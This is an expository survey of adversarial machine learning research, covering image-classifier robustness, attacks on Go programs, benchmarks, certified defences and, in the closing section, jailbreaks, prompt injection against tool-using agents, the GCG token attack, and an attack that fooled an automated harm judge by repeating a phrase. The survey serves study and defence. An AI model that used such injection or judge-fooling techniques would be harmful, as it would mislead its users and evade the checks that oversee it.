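In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues make a similar complaint based on what happens in practice. They argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the criticism for network intrusion detection systems. An outsider cannot see the gradients of such a system and usually cannot query it.

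This evidence concerns the attackers' method more than what they can achieve. Lowd and Meek's spammers could find good words using only test messages, without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best one and repeats the process. That search is slower than one with gradients, but it may find the same weaknesses. Attackers also have little reason to use a complicated method while a simple one works, so their current methods are a poor guide to what they would do against a better defence.

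Eykholt and colleagues criticise attack papers for assuming too much. Their example is a 2023 paper about a hospital system that flags staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who opens other records to make one improper access look normal. The paper assumes this person has full access to the detection model, which the hospital's IT staff would normally run.

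The attacker also needs to know a large part of the access log, which contains 82,498 entries in an average week. Thirty per cent of that is 24,749 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. The comparison is rough because one patient can produce several entries, but the gap is more than a hundredfold. With help from the IT staff, the attacker could simply bypass the detector.

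Eykholt and colleagues also object to testing a model in isolation from the system around it. All 31 evasion defences in an IBM software library either improve the model or filter its inputs. But an attacker usually has to study a system before attacking it, and a company may notice the unusual queries and stop the attack at that stage.

The criticism is convincing when a paper claims that hospital staff could carry out the attack, but less so when applied to white-box tests of defences, which show whether a defence depends on attackers not knowing how it works. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame the field's slow progress partly on a lack of rigorous, standardised tests.

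### The cost to a whole system

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask when a robust model is worth its cost to a company. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *z* the accuracy that the company gives up for robustness, and *p* the share of inputs that come from attackers. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs. The expected costs are then equal when

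$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p=(1-A+z)\big[c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\big]$$

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to *z* = *Ap*. For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy and a 1% share of attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. This threshold changes a great deal if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary error.

| Cost of a successful attack | Lowest acceptable accuracy of the robust model |
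|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary error | 94.05% |
| 10 times an ordinary error | 86.3% |
| 100 times an ordinary error | 47.3% |

Raff and colleagues recognise that fraud can cost far more than an ordinary mistake. They still advise most companies against robust models, mainly because they consider attacks rare and think cheaper measures can make them rarer. For example, a company can require registration, check some decisions by hand, or retrain its model so that old attacks stop working. Training a robust model can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. However, the formula is only as reliable as its estimates of how often attacks occur, which are Raff and colleagues' own judgements.

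In one of their own cases, Raff and colleagues see hardly any alternative to a robust model. Researchers took apart an antivirus program made by Cylance and found the text it treated as a sign of harmless software. Adding this text to malicious files got them past the program, much as adding good words had got spam past filters. Cylance had to give the program to its customers, so it could not keep attackers from studying it. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust models are most useful when attackers can get hold of the model in this way or have already stolen it.

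### What tests with small changes can show

Tests with small changes are still useful as a minimum requirement, since an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones. If someone can defeat a copyright filter with nearly invisible changes, then someone with the same knowledge and resources who can also crop the film can defeat it too. But a filter that passes the test may still fail on larger changes.

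Gilmer and colleagues showed how large this gap can be. They tested the best defence then known for MNIST digits, which nobody had broken within its limit of 0.3 per pixel. When they changed only the background, without that limit, accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which fooled the model after a median of six tries and required no knowledge of how the model worked.

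Measuring a model's worst-case error can also be worthwhile when there is no attacker, because it helps show what the model has learned. Szegedy and colleagues were studying this question. Gilmer and colleagues accept this reason, but ask researchers motivated by it to present their work as a contribution to machine learning rather than security. Goodfellow adds that basic research on small changes may also help with security later.

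Ad blocking comes closer to the standard test than the stop sign does. In the talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini judges attacks by whether they contain new ideas, target a real system and have a realistic threat model. Attacks on ad blockers meet all three criteria. Some ad blockers recognise advertisements by their appearance and run in the visitor's browser, so a website's owner can download the blocker and study it, which gives the owner white-box access. The owner also controls the advertisement's pixels and has a reason to keep changes small, because the advertisement should look normal to visitors. But visitors never see the unaltered advertisement, so the changed version doesn't have to be indistinguishable from the original.

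### When one kind of robustness costs another

In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved that even in a simple statistical setting, a model cannot be made robust to every kind of change at once. Researchers therefore cannot solve the problem just by testing more kinds. The example below is based on the same idea.

Suppose every input belongs to class +1 or class −1 and consists of 101 numbers. One of them, the strong number, equals the class in 95% of inputs and has the opposite sign in the rest. The other 100, the weak numbers, each average 0.2 in class +1 and −0.2 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak number is a poor predictor of the class, but the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign matches the class 97.7% of the time.

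The table shows the accuracy of two classifiers against each of two attackers. The first attacker may shift every number by up to 0.4, while the second may change a single number by up to 2.

| The classifier uses | No attack | Every number shifted by 0.4 | One number changed by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong number | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The average of the weak numbers | 97.7% | 2.3% | 96.4% |

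Shifting every number by 0.4 moves the average of the weak numbers from 0.2 to −0.2 but cannot change the sign of the strong number. Changing a single number by 2 can reverse the sign of the strong number, but it can move the average of the weak numbers by only 0.02.

Combining the two classifiers does not help. Take an input of class +1 and change its strong number from +1 to −1. Then take an input of class −1 whose strong number is −1, and raise each of its weak numbers by 0.4. In both inputs, the strong number is now −1 and the weak numbers average about 0.2. Nothing in the numbers now distinguishes the two classes, so a classifier that gets one input right gets the other wrong.

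In the example above, the designer has to give up one kind of protection to get the other, and so needs to know which attacker is more likely or would do more damage. This trade-off is a stronger finding than the MNIST defence's failure on altered backgrounds, which shows only that protection against small changes did not extend to large ones.

### An attacker bound only by the rules of Go

The dispute over how visible a change may be does not arise in the board game Go, because an attacker may make any legal move and the rules determine who has won. Two players take turns placing stones, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and score points for territory. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, plays far better than any human, so mediocre play cannot explain its failures.

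KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It also searches possible continuations, and its strength depends on how many it examines per move (the number of "visits"). Without this search it plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary played many games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It planned ahead by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In this threat model, the attacker can run KataGo on any position but cannot see its parameters, so the attacker has less access than anyone who downloads the program.

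The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Training against the new version produced an adversary with a different strategy. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows how often this adversary beat KataGo without the restriction on passing.

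| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but searching with 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it was not beating KataGo by playing well. Training it took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. People adapted the trick more successfully, and a Go expert on the team who learned it from the game records won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

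### Later defences and new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. The retrained adversary won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits, still using a ring but in a slightly different way.

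In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first of these two, they trained an adversary against KataGo and then retrained KataGo against that adversary, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows the results of adversaries trained against each defended program.

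| Defence | Visits per move | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with newer attacks added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The vision transformer was weaker than KataGo and, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. But it failed in the same way, so KataGo's type of network was not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training a program against itself causes it, because such a program rarely meets a strategy that it would not choose.

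All four adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. The differences between these forms are subtle to people and make the attack no harder for them to stop, but what KataGo learned from one form did not carry over to the next. The researchers also found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. An adversary using this trick won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, where KataGo is still superhuman.

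The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. A separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program's training, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended program at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

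### Too weak an attacker, or one without limits

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two errors. One is to assume an attacker weaker than real ones. In May 2023, KataGo looked safe against the old adversary, but a real opponent could train a new one. Testing a copyright filter only against invisible changes is the same error, because someone streaming a match can crop the picture.

The other error is to demand security against an attacker with no stated limits. Go is too complex for any program to play perfectly, so every program has weaknesses, and an attacker with enough computing power could train a stronger program. Wang and colleagues didn't want to count this as an attack, so they recorded how much computation the adversary needed and looked for one that beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo can beat. Tseng and colleagues likewise include the computation needed for a successful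 attack in their definition of robustness.

The standard attacker on images can be both too weak and too strong, because it is allowed only small changes to the image but knows everything about the model. For the copyright filter, a more useful threat model would allow any change that leaves the match watchable, but only as many uploads as the site permits before it closes an account. The attacker would not know the filter's parameters unless the company had released or leaked them. A filter that stops this attacker is useful even if someone with unlimited uploads could get past it.

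## 2017 to 2026: measured progress against a fully specified attacker

Robustness is easiest to measure when everyone tests against the same attacker. On CIFAR-10, most researchers have settled on an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and may change each colour value in a photograph by at most 8/255. They have competed under these rules since 2017, so the results show how much progress they have made on the narrowest version of the problem.

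### Adversarial training

The two defences that survived the 2018 re-test of ICLR papers both trained the network on adversarial examples. The standard form of this method comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which Madry and colleagues published in 2017. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the loss *L* small on the training pictures. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst permitted version of each picture:

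$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that minimize that loss. The formula resembles the one for robust accuracy, but it uses the loss instead of a count of errors, so both sides can follow a gradient.

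Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). It does the following for each picture:

1. Choose a random starting change, within the limit ε for every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values of the altered picture.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
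4. If the total change to a value now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. Also cut back any value outside the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually ten times on CIFAR-10.

As a formula, with "proj" for the cutting back in step 4, one round is

$$\delta^{t}=\text{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose the limit is 8 and the step is 2, both in units of 1/255. If one colour value starts with a change of −3 and its gradient stays positive, the change goes to −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. The next step would take it to 9, so the program cuts it back to 8, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, more than the 16 units between the lower and upper limits, so any value can reach either limit from any starting point.

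The program then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. When the same picture comes up again, the program computes a new change against the updated weights. The network therefore never trains on a fixed list of attacks, unlike a spam filter retrained on last month's spam. This method requires extra gradient calculations. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

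### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Results are not comparable when researchers each test their own defences with their own attacks. Since 2020, most researchers have instead used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to adjust.

| Attack | How it works |
|---|---|
| PGD with the usual loss | Follows the gradient and adjusts its own step size |
| PGD with a ratio of logit differences | The same, but keeps working when the logits are very large |
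| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label |
| Square Attack | Changes the picture at random, without gradients, and keeps changes that help |

The attacks run in this order, and each one runs only on the pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The second attack avoids the fault that made defensive distillation look strong. It divides the difference between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 6, 4 and 1, and the correct class has the 6, the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 20, the ratio is 40/100, which is still 0.4, so high confidence alone no longer makes the gradient vanish.

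RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the designers' results. AutoAttack generates new images for each model, but it always uses the same four attacks, so a defence could stop them all without being robust. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues gave this reason for excluding three kinds of defence in their 2021 paper, *RobustBench*.

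The leaderboard excludes models with zero gradients, such as those that round their input, because most attacks get no direction from them. Croce and colleagues did not know of any competitive defence that relied on zero gradients alone. They also exclude models that make random choices while classifying. Randomness weakens standard attacks, and the meaning of robust accuracy is unclear if the same picture can get different answers. Finally, they exclude models that solve an optimisation problem for every picture, because getting a gradient through all those steps is very difficult or takes a lot of computation. Testing any of these defences properly requires an attack built for that defence, and the organisers had no standard way to build one. They acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift them if reliable tests appear.

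Later experience supports their caution. Diffusion-based purification, a popular defence outside the rules, uses an image generator to add noise to a picture and then remove it before the picture reaches the classifier. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey combined with a testing program, reports that this defence collapsed in 2025 once attackers correctly computed its gradients and sampled its randomness.

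The organisers also invite outsiders to attack the models on the list, and count the result if it is lower than AutoAttack's. A leaderboard figure is still only an upper bound on a model's accuracy under attack, because a stronger attack could lower it. For example, AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy for the defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer. Within AutoAttack, the black-box Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks run before it, a warning sign in the 2019 guidelines. When the organisers repeated Square Attack from 30 starting points, accuracy fell to 7.40%. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence left 0.16%, though on a different network.

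### The record on CIFAR-10

The table shows the rise in robust accuracy at 8/255, alongside accuracy on unaltered pictures. The 2025 figures come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, who ran AutoAttack on their own model. All other figures come from RobustBench.

| Year | Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
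|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled pictures | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra pictures and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer, longer training | 95.76% | 74.97% |

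These figures have mostly held up, unlike those that collapsed in 2018 and 2020. The 2017 model is one of the most frequently attacked in the field, and it still classifies 44% of the pictures correctly. But progress has slowed, with a gain of almost 22 percentage points in the first three years and about 8 in the next four. Much of the gain came from training on more pictures. On one widely used network design, WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy rose from 59.53% in 2019 to 67.31% in 2023, after researchers trained an image generator to supply 20 million new pictures.

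The 2025 result calls for some caution because it was not on the leaderboard in April 2026, and AutoAttack alone had already overestimated the robustness of one leading model. Adding a method called MeanSparse to the 2024 record holder appeared to raise its robust accuracy to 75.28%. An attack that replaced MeanSparse with a smoother step when calculating the gradient then lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's. Nobody has reported a similar failure for the vision transformer, but its lead comes entirely from better accuracy on unaltered pictures. Attacks turn 21.7% of its correct answers into errors, compared with 21.3% for the 2024 model and 49.5% for the 2017 one.

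The transformer design itself added little. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the smaller of the two transformers reached 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the training data, while the best earlier network reached 71.07%. They set their record with a larger transformer and 10,000 passes.

Research on image generators may bring further gains. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes a method that also uses a generator's internal representation of pictures as a training signal. The method improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked pictures from CIFAR-10 and two harder collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The harder collections still leave plenty of room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of unaltered pictures and 42.66% of attacked ones.

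### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually don't report how accurate an ordinary model would be on the same pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for all 98 models on the CIFAR-10 list, the newest of which date from 2024. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% right. The ten most robust models average 93.65%, so they make almost thirteen times as many errors on unattacked pictures. This is partly because they use weaker architectures. But in the 41 cases where Bunzel could match a robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the robust models were still 7.9 points less accurate on average.

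Designers have some control over the balance between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy under attack. Many use a training formula called TRADES, which adds two terms. One rewards correct answers on ordinary pictures, and the other, weighted by a number β, penalises the network when an attack changes its answer. For one of Wu and colleagues' transformers, lowering β from 6 to 3 improved accuracy without an attack from 93.07% to 94.35% and robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.31%. Lowering it again to 2 raised accuracy without an attack by almost a point, to 95.21%, and reduced robust accuracy by about a tenth of a point, to 71.22%.

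These figures make it possible to refine the break-even calculation by Raff and colleagues, who assumed that attacks would not raise a robust model's error rate. With the measured robust accuracy instead, the 2024 record model makes fewer errors than an ordinary model with accuracy *A* if the attackers' share *p* of the inputs satisfies

$$0.7371\,p\ >\ (A-0.9368)(1-p)$$

*p* has to exceed 7.3% against the best ordinary classifier (*A* = 0.995), but only 1.5% against the ordinary network on the leaderboard (*A* = 0.9478).

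### How much more computing would help

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether robust accuracy was stuck at about 71% because researchers had trained too small a network on too few pictures. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures. They also varied the quality of the pictures by using several generators and settings. For perfect synthetic data, the formula they fitted to the results is

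$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here *L* is a loss that combines performance with and without an attack, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but *E* remains. Lower-quality pictures make *E* larger.

For adversarial training of this kind, the computing needed is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. Someone with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger network and more pictures. The formula gives the lowest loss when

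$$N\propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D\propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where *C* is the amount of computing. The fitted exponents were 0.48 and 0.52, so with 100 times as much computing, the network should grow about 9-fold and the data about 11-fold. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its data. With the same amount of computing, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%, about one point more. A larger network and 500 million training samples then gave the record of 73.71%.

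The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. The record model took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. The estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, so the exact number is unreliable, but it would have to be too high by an enormous factor for scaling alone to be practical.

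The test itself may account for part of the predicted ceiling. RobustBench's organisers use a limit of 8/255 because a change that small should not alter a picture's correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this by showing three members of their team, and the language model GPT-4, the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. The three people's average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on these than on the originals. The researchers classed 727 as invalid because fewer than two of the four participants had chosen the original label and no person had chosen it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people had given the same wrong answer, apparently because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

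If the three people would have classified all the other 7,371 altered pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This match is weaker evidence than it appears because the attack targeted the network, not the people, who could also take their time. The 90.46% is therefore not a human robust accuracy, and a different network would have failed on different pictures and produced a different figure. The researchers also acknowledge that three colleagues are a very small sample. The finding that some pictures no longer fit their labels is more secure, and it means that a fair target is below 100%. Without the 727 invalid pictures, the people score 96.46% and the network 79.49%, so the network is still 17 points short.

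Scaling looks more favourable in a 2026 study of text, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, which measured how much adversarial training it takes to bring an attack's success rate on a spam classifier below 10%. The classifiers were versions of Pythia, a family of language models in many sizes. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose words or word fragments to insert into a message. The computing needed for the defence grew as model size to the power of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The computing needed for ordinary training grew faster, so the defence's share of the total fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

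This does not contradict the image results, because the goal was easier. A spam classifier has only two classes, the target allowed one attack in ten to succeed, and the attack always stopped after 128 rounds, however large the model was. A spammer with more compute could run the attack for longer. The quality of the training attack mattered here too, since no model of any size reached the target when trained against randomly chosen words instead of GCG.

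### Proofs instead of attacks

All these robust accuracies could fall if someone finds a better attack. A certified defence rules that out for a given picture and a given limit. The most flexible method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. Most of the kinds of defence that RobustBench excludes only make attacks harder to compute, but it mentions their work as an exception.

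The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most frequent answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every colour value. Let *p* be the probability that the classifier calls a noisy copy "cat". If *p* is above one half, the answer stays "cat" for every picture within a straight-line distance *R* of the original:

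$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a standard normal variable has a 90% chance of falling below 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof rests on the fact that an attacker who moves the picture also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and for a small move the old and new clouds overlap heavily. A classifier that answers "cat" on 90% of the old cloud must therefore still do so on much of the new one. How much it loses depends on where its "cat" region lies. The worst case is a region with a flat edge at right angles to the attacker's move, which contains everything behind that edge. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that no other region with the same *p* loses more.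 In this worst case only the distance to the edge matters. The edge begins σΦ⁻¹(*p*) away from the centre of the cloud, and a move of length ‖δ‖ brings the centre that much closer, so

$$P(\text{cat after the move})\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

The right side is at least one half as long as ‖δ‖ is no greater than *R*. In the example it falls as follows.

| Length of the attacker's move | Lowest possible share of "cat" answers |
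|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 24% |

Beyond 0.64, the proof no longer rules out a successful attack, though there may not be one. The proof does not depend on the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size.

The defender has to estimate *p*. If the network labels 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat", *p* is at least 0.897 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 0.63. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius is only about 1.9. More noise increases the radius for a given *p*, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers *p*. Classifying one picture this way takes 100,000 runs of the network.

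Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. Although these percentages are close to the CIFAR-10 record, the limit is much stricter for an attacker who spreads the change over the whole picture. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, a straight-line distance of 0.5 allows each value to change by only 0.5/√150,528, about a third of one brightness level out of 255. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per picture, the radius of 0.64 from the example allows a change of about 2.9/255 to every value, well short of 8/255.

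Other certified defences work directly with a limit on each colour value. The simplest version starts with the range of values each pixel could have after an attack, then calculates the range of outputs for each layer in turn. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest score for every other class, no attack within the limit can succeed. The calculated ranges are often wider than necessary. For example, if two parts of a layer both equal *x*, and *x* lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but a calculation that treats them separately gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors grow from layer to layer, so engineers have to train the network to keep its ranges narrow.

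One such network, from 2020, is on the RobustBench list. It is provably correct on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255 and classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures. No other entry in the table of records has a proven lower bound. But the network gets only 44.73% of unaltered pictures right, less than half as many as the 2024 record holder.

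Most classifiers not designed for certification do badly on such proofs even when attacks on them fail, which is why Croce and colleagues don't rank models by certified accuracy. So a picture without a certificate isn't necessarily easy to attack. A certificate shows only that the classifier's answer would stay the same for nearby pictures, not that the answer is correct. If an attacker has already changed a picture enough for it to be misclassified, the defender may compute a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

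Certificates also cover only the kind of change named in the proof, which usually leaves out even a one-pixel shift. Adversarial training has the same weakness. Talluri reports that when researchers tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, the models did worse than random guessing if scored by each one's worst result. The software used to verify neural networks can also be wrong, and Talluri describes a test that found bugs in three established programs.

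### How cryptographers would judge these figures

In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Carlini said that an attacker facing a model with 70% robust accuracy will probably succeed once in four tries. The 2024 record model has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so an attacker who tries four randomly chosen pictures has a 1 − 0.7371⁴, or about 70%, chance of at least one success.

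Cryptographers expect far more. AES-128, a standard cipher, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Carlini said that cryptographers would call it broken if someone could find the key in 2¹²⁷ steps, although that would still take longer than the universe is likely to last. He estimated that a country could manage at most about 2⁸⁰ steps, so a 2¹²⁷-step attack would have to become 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) times faster before anyone could use it. A random guess at an AES-128 key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, while an attack on a random CIFAR-10 picture ended in an error with probability 2⁻⁰·⁸ in 2017 and 2⁻¹·⁹ in 2024.

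This comparison sets an unfair standard for machine learning's error rates. Carlini points out that a cipher only has to be secure, while a classifier first has to be useful. Cryptographers can also design a problem to be hard, and adding one bit to the key doubles the work of trying every key. A classifier has to handle whatever pictures it receives, including some that people can't label, and it has no secret key to hide from a white-box attacker. The probabilities also measure different things. Each new guess at a key has another chance of being right, but for 74% of the pictures, no known attack works on the 2024 model, however often someone repeats it. This difference matters when an attacker has to use one particular picture.

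No one has proved that AES is secure against every attack, so the lack of a general proof does not distinguish machine learning from cryptography. The designers of AES could show that particular known attacks fail, and Carlini attributes much of the confidence in such ciphers to decades of failed attempts to break them. He thinks confidence in machine learning defences might grow the same way, though he would prefer a defence that someone can explain. Randomised smoothing already provides a guarantee against every attack within its limit, which AES does not.

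The comparison with cryptography is fairer when it concerns safety margins. Cryptographers worry about even tiny weaknesses and keep a large margin because attacks only get better. Image classifiers have no such margin. AutoAttack, which was designed to run on a modest computing budget, already succeeds on about a fifth of the pictures that the best models classify correctly.

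## 2022 to 2026: language model defences tested on fixed lists of attacks

In the 2020s, many researchers who study adversarial attacks turned from image classifiers to large language models, programs that produce text in response to text. They distinguish two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, users try to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools to send messages, change files or pay bills. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that researchers were testing defences against these attacks less rigorously than others had tested defences for image classifiers a decade earlier.

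### From pixels to words

Most image attacks follow a gradient, which works because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The gradient shows how the numbers representing a token should change, but usually no token has exactly those numbers, so the attacker has to pick a nearby one and may get a very different result. The gradient attack GCG looks for 20 tokens to add to a request, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. GCG normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.

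The attacker also has no perturbation budget. A general formula for the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{s\in S}\ J\big(f(s)\big)$$

where *S* is the set of texts the attacker can submit, *f*(*s*) is what the model does in response, and *J* is a judgement of how well this achieves the attacker's goal. For an image classifier, *S* contained only slightly altered versions of one picture, and *J* compared two labels. For a jailbreak, *S* contains every text the model accepts, whether or not it resembles an earlier one. For a prompt injection, it contains everything the attacker can write in one place, such as a product review.

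The judgement *J* is also less reliable. Researchers often use another machine learning model to decide whether an answer to a dangerous question is really harmful, and an attack can fool that model too. When Nasr and colleagues trained a program to attack one defence, it got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, without achieving anything useful. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Attacks on agents are easier to judge, because a program can check whether the agent has sent the money.

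In most of computer security, people find the best attacks, and programs only help them. Image classifiers were an exception, because a simple algorithm such as projected gradient descent could break defences far more reliably than any person. Language models are closer to the usual pattern, because people can try stories, false claims of authority and changes of wording, and experts regularly succeed where algorithms have failed.

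### Why researchers went back to fixed lists

Researchers had no fast and reliable attack algorithm, so they tested defences with lists of attacks from earlier papers, or they briefly ran a general-purpose algorithm such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Both tests limited the attacker artificially, as had the tests that misled the designers of image defences.

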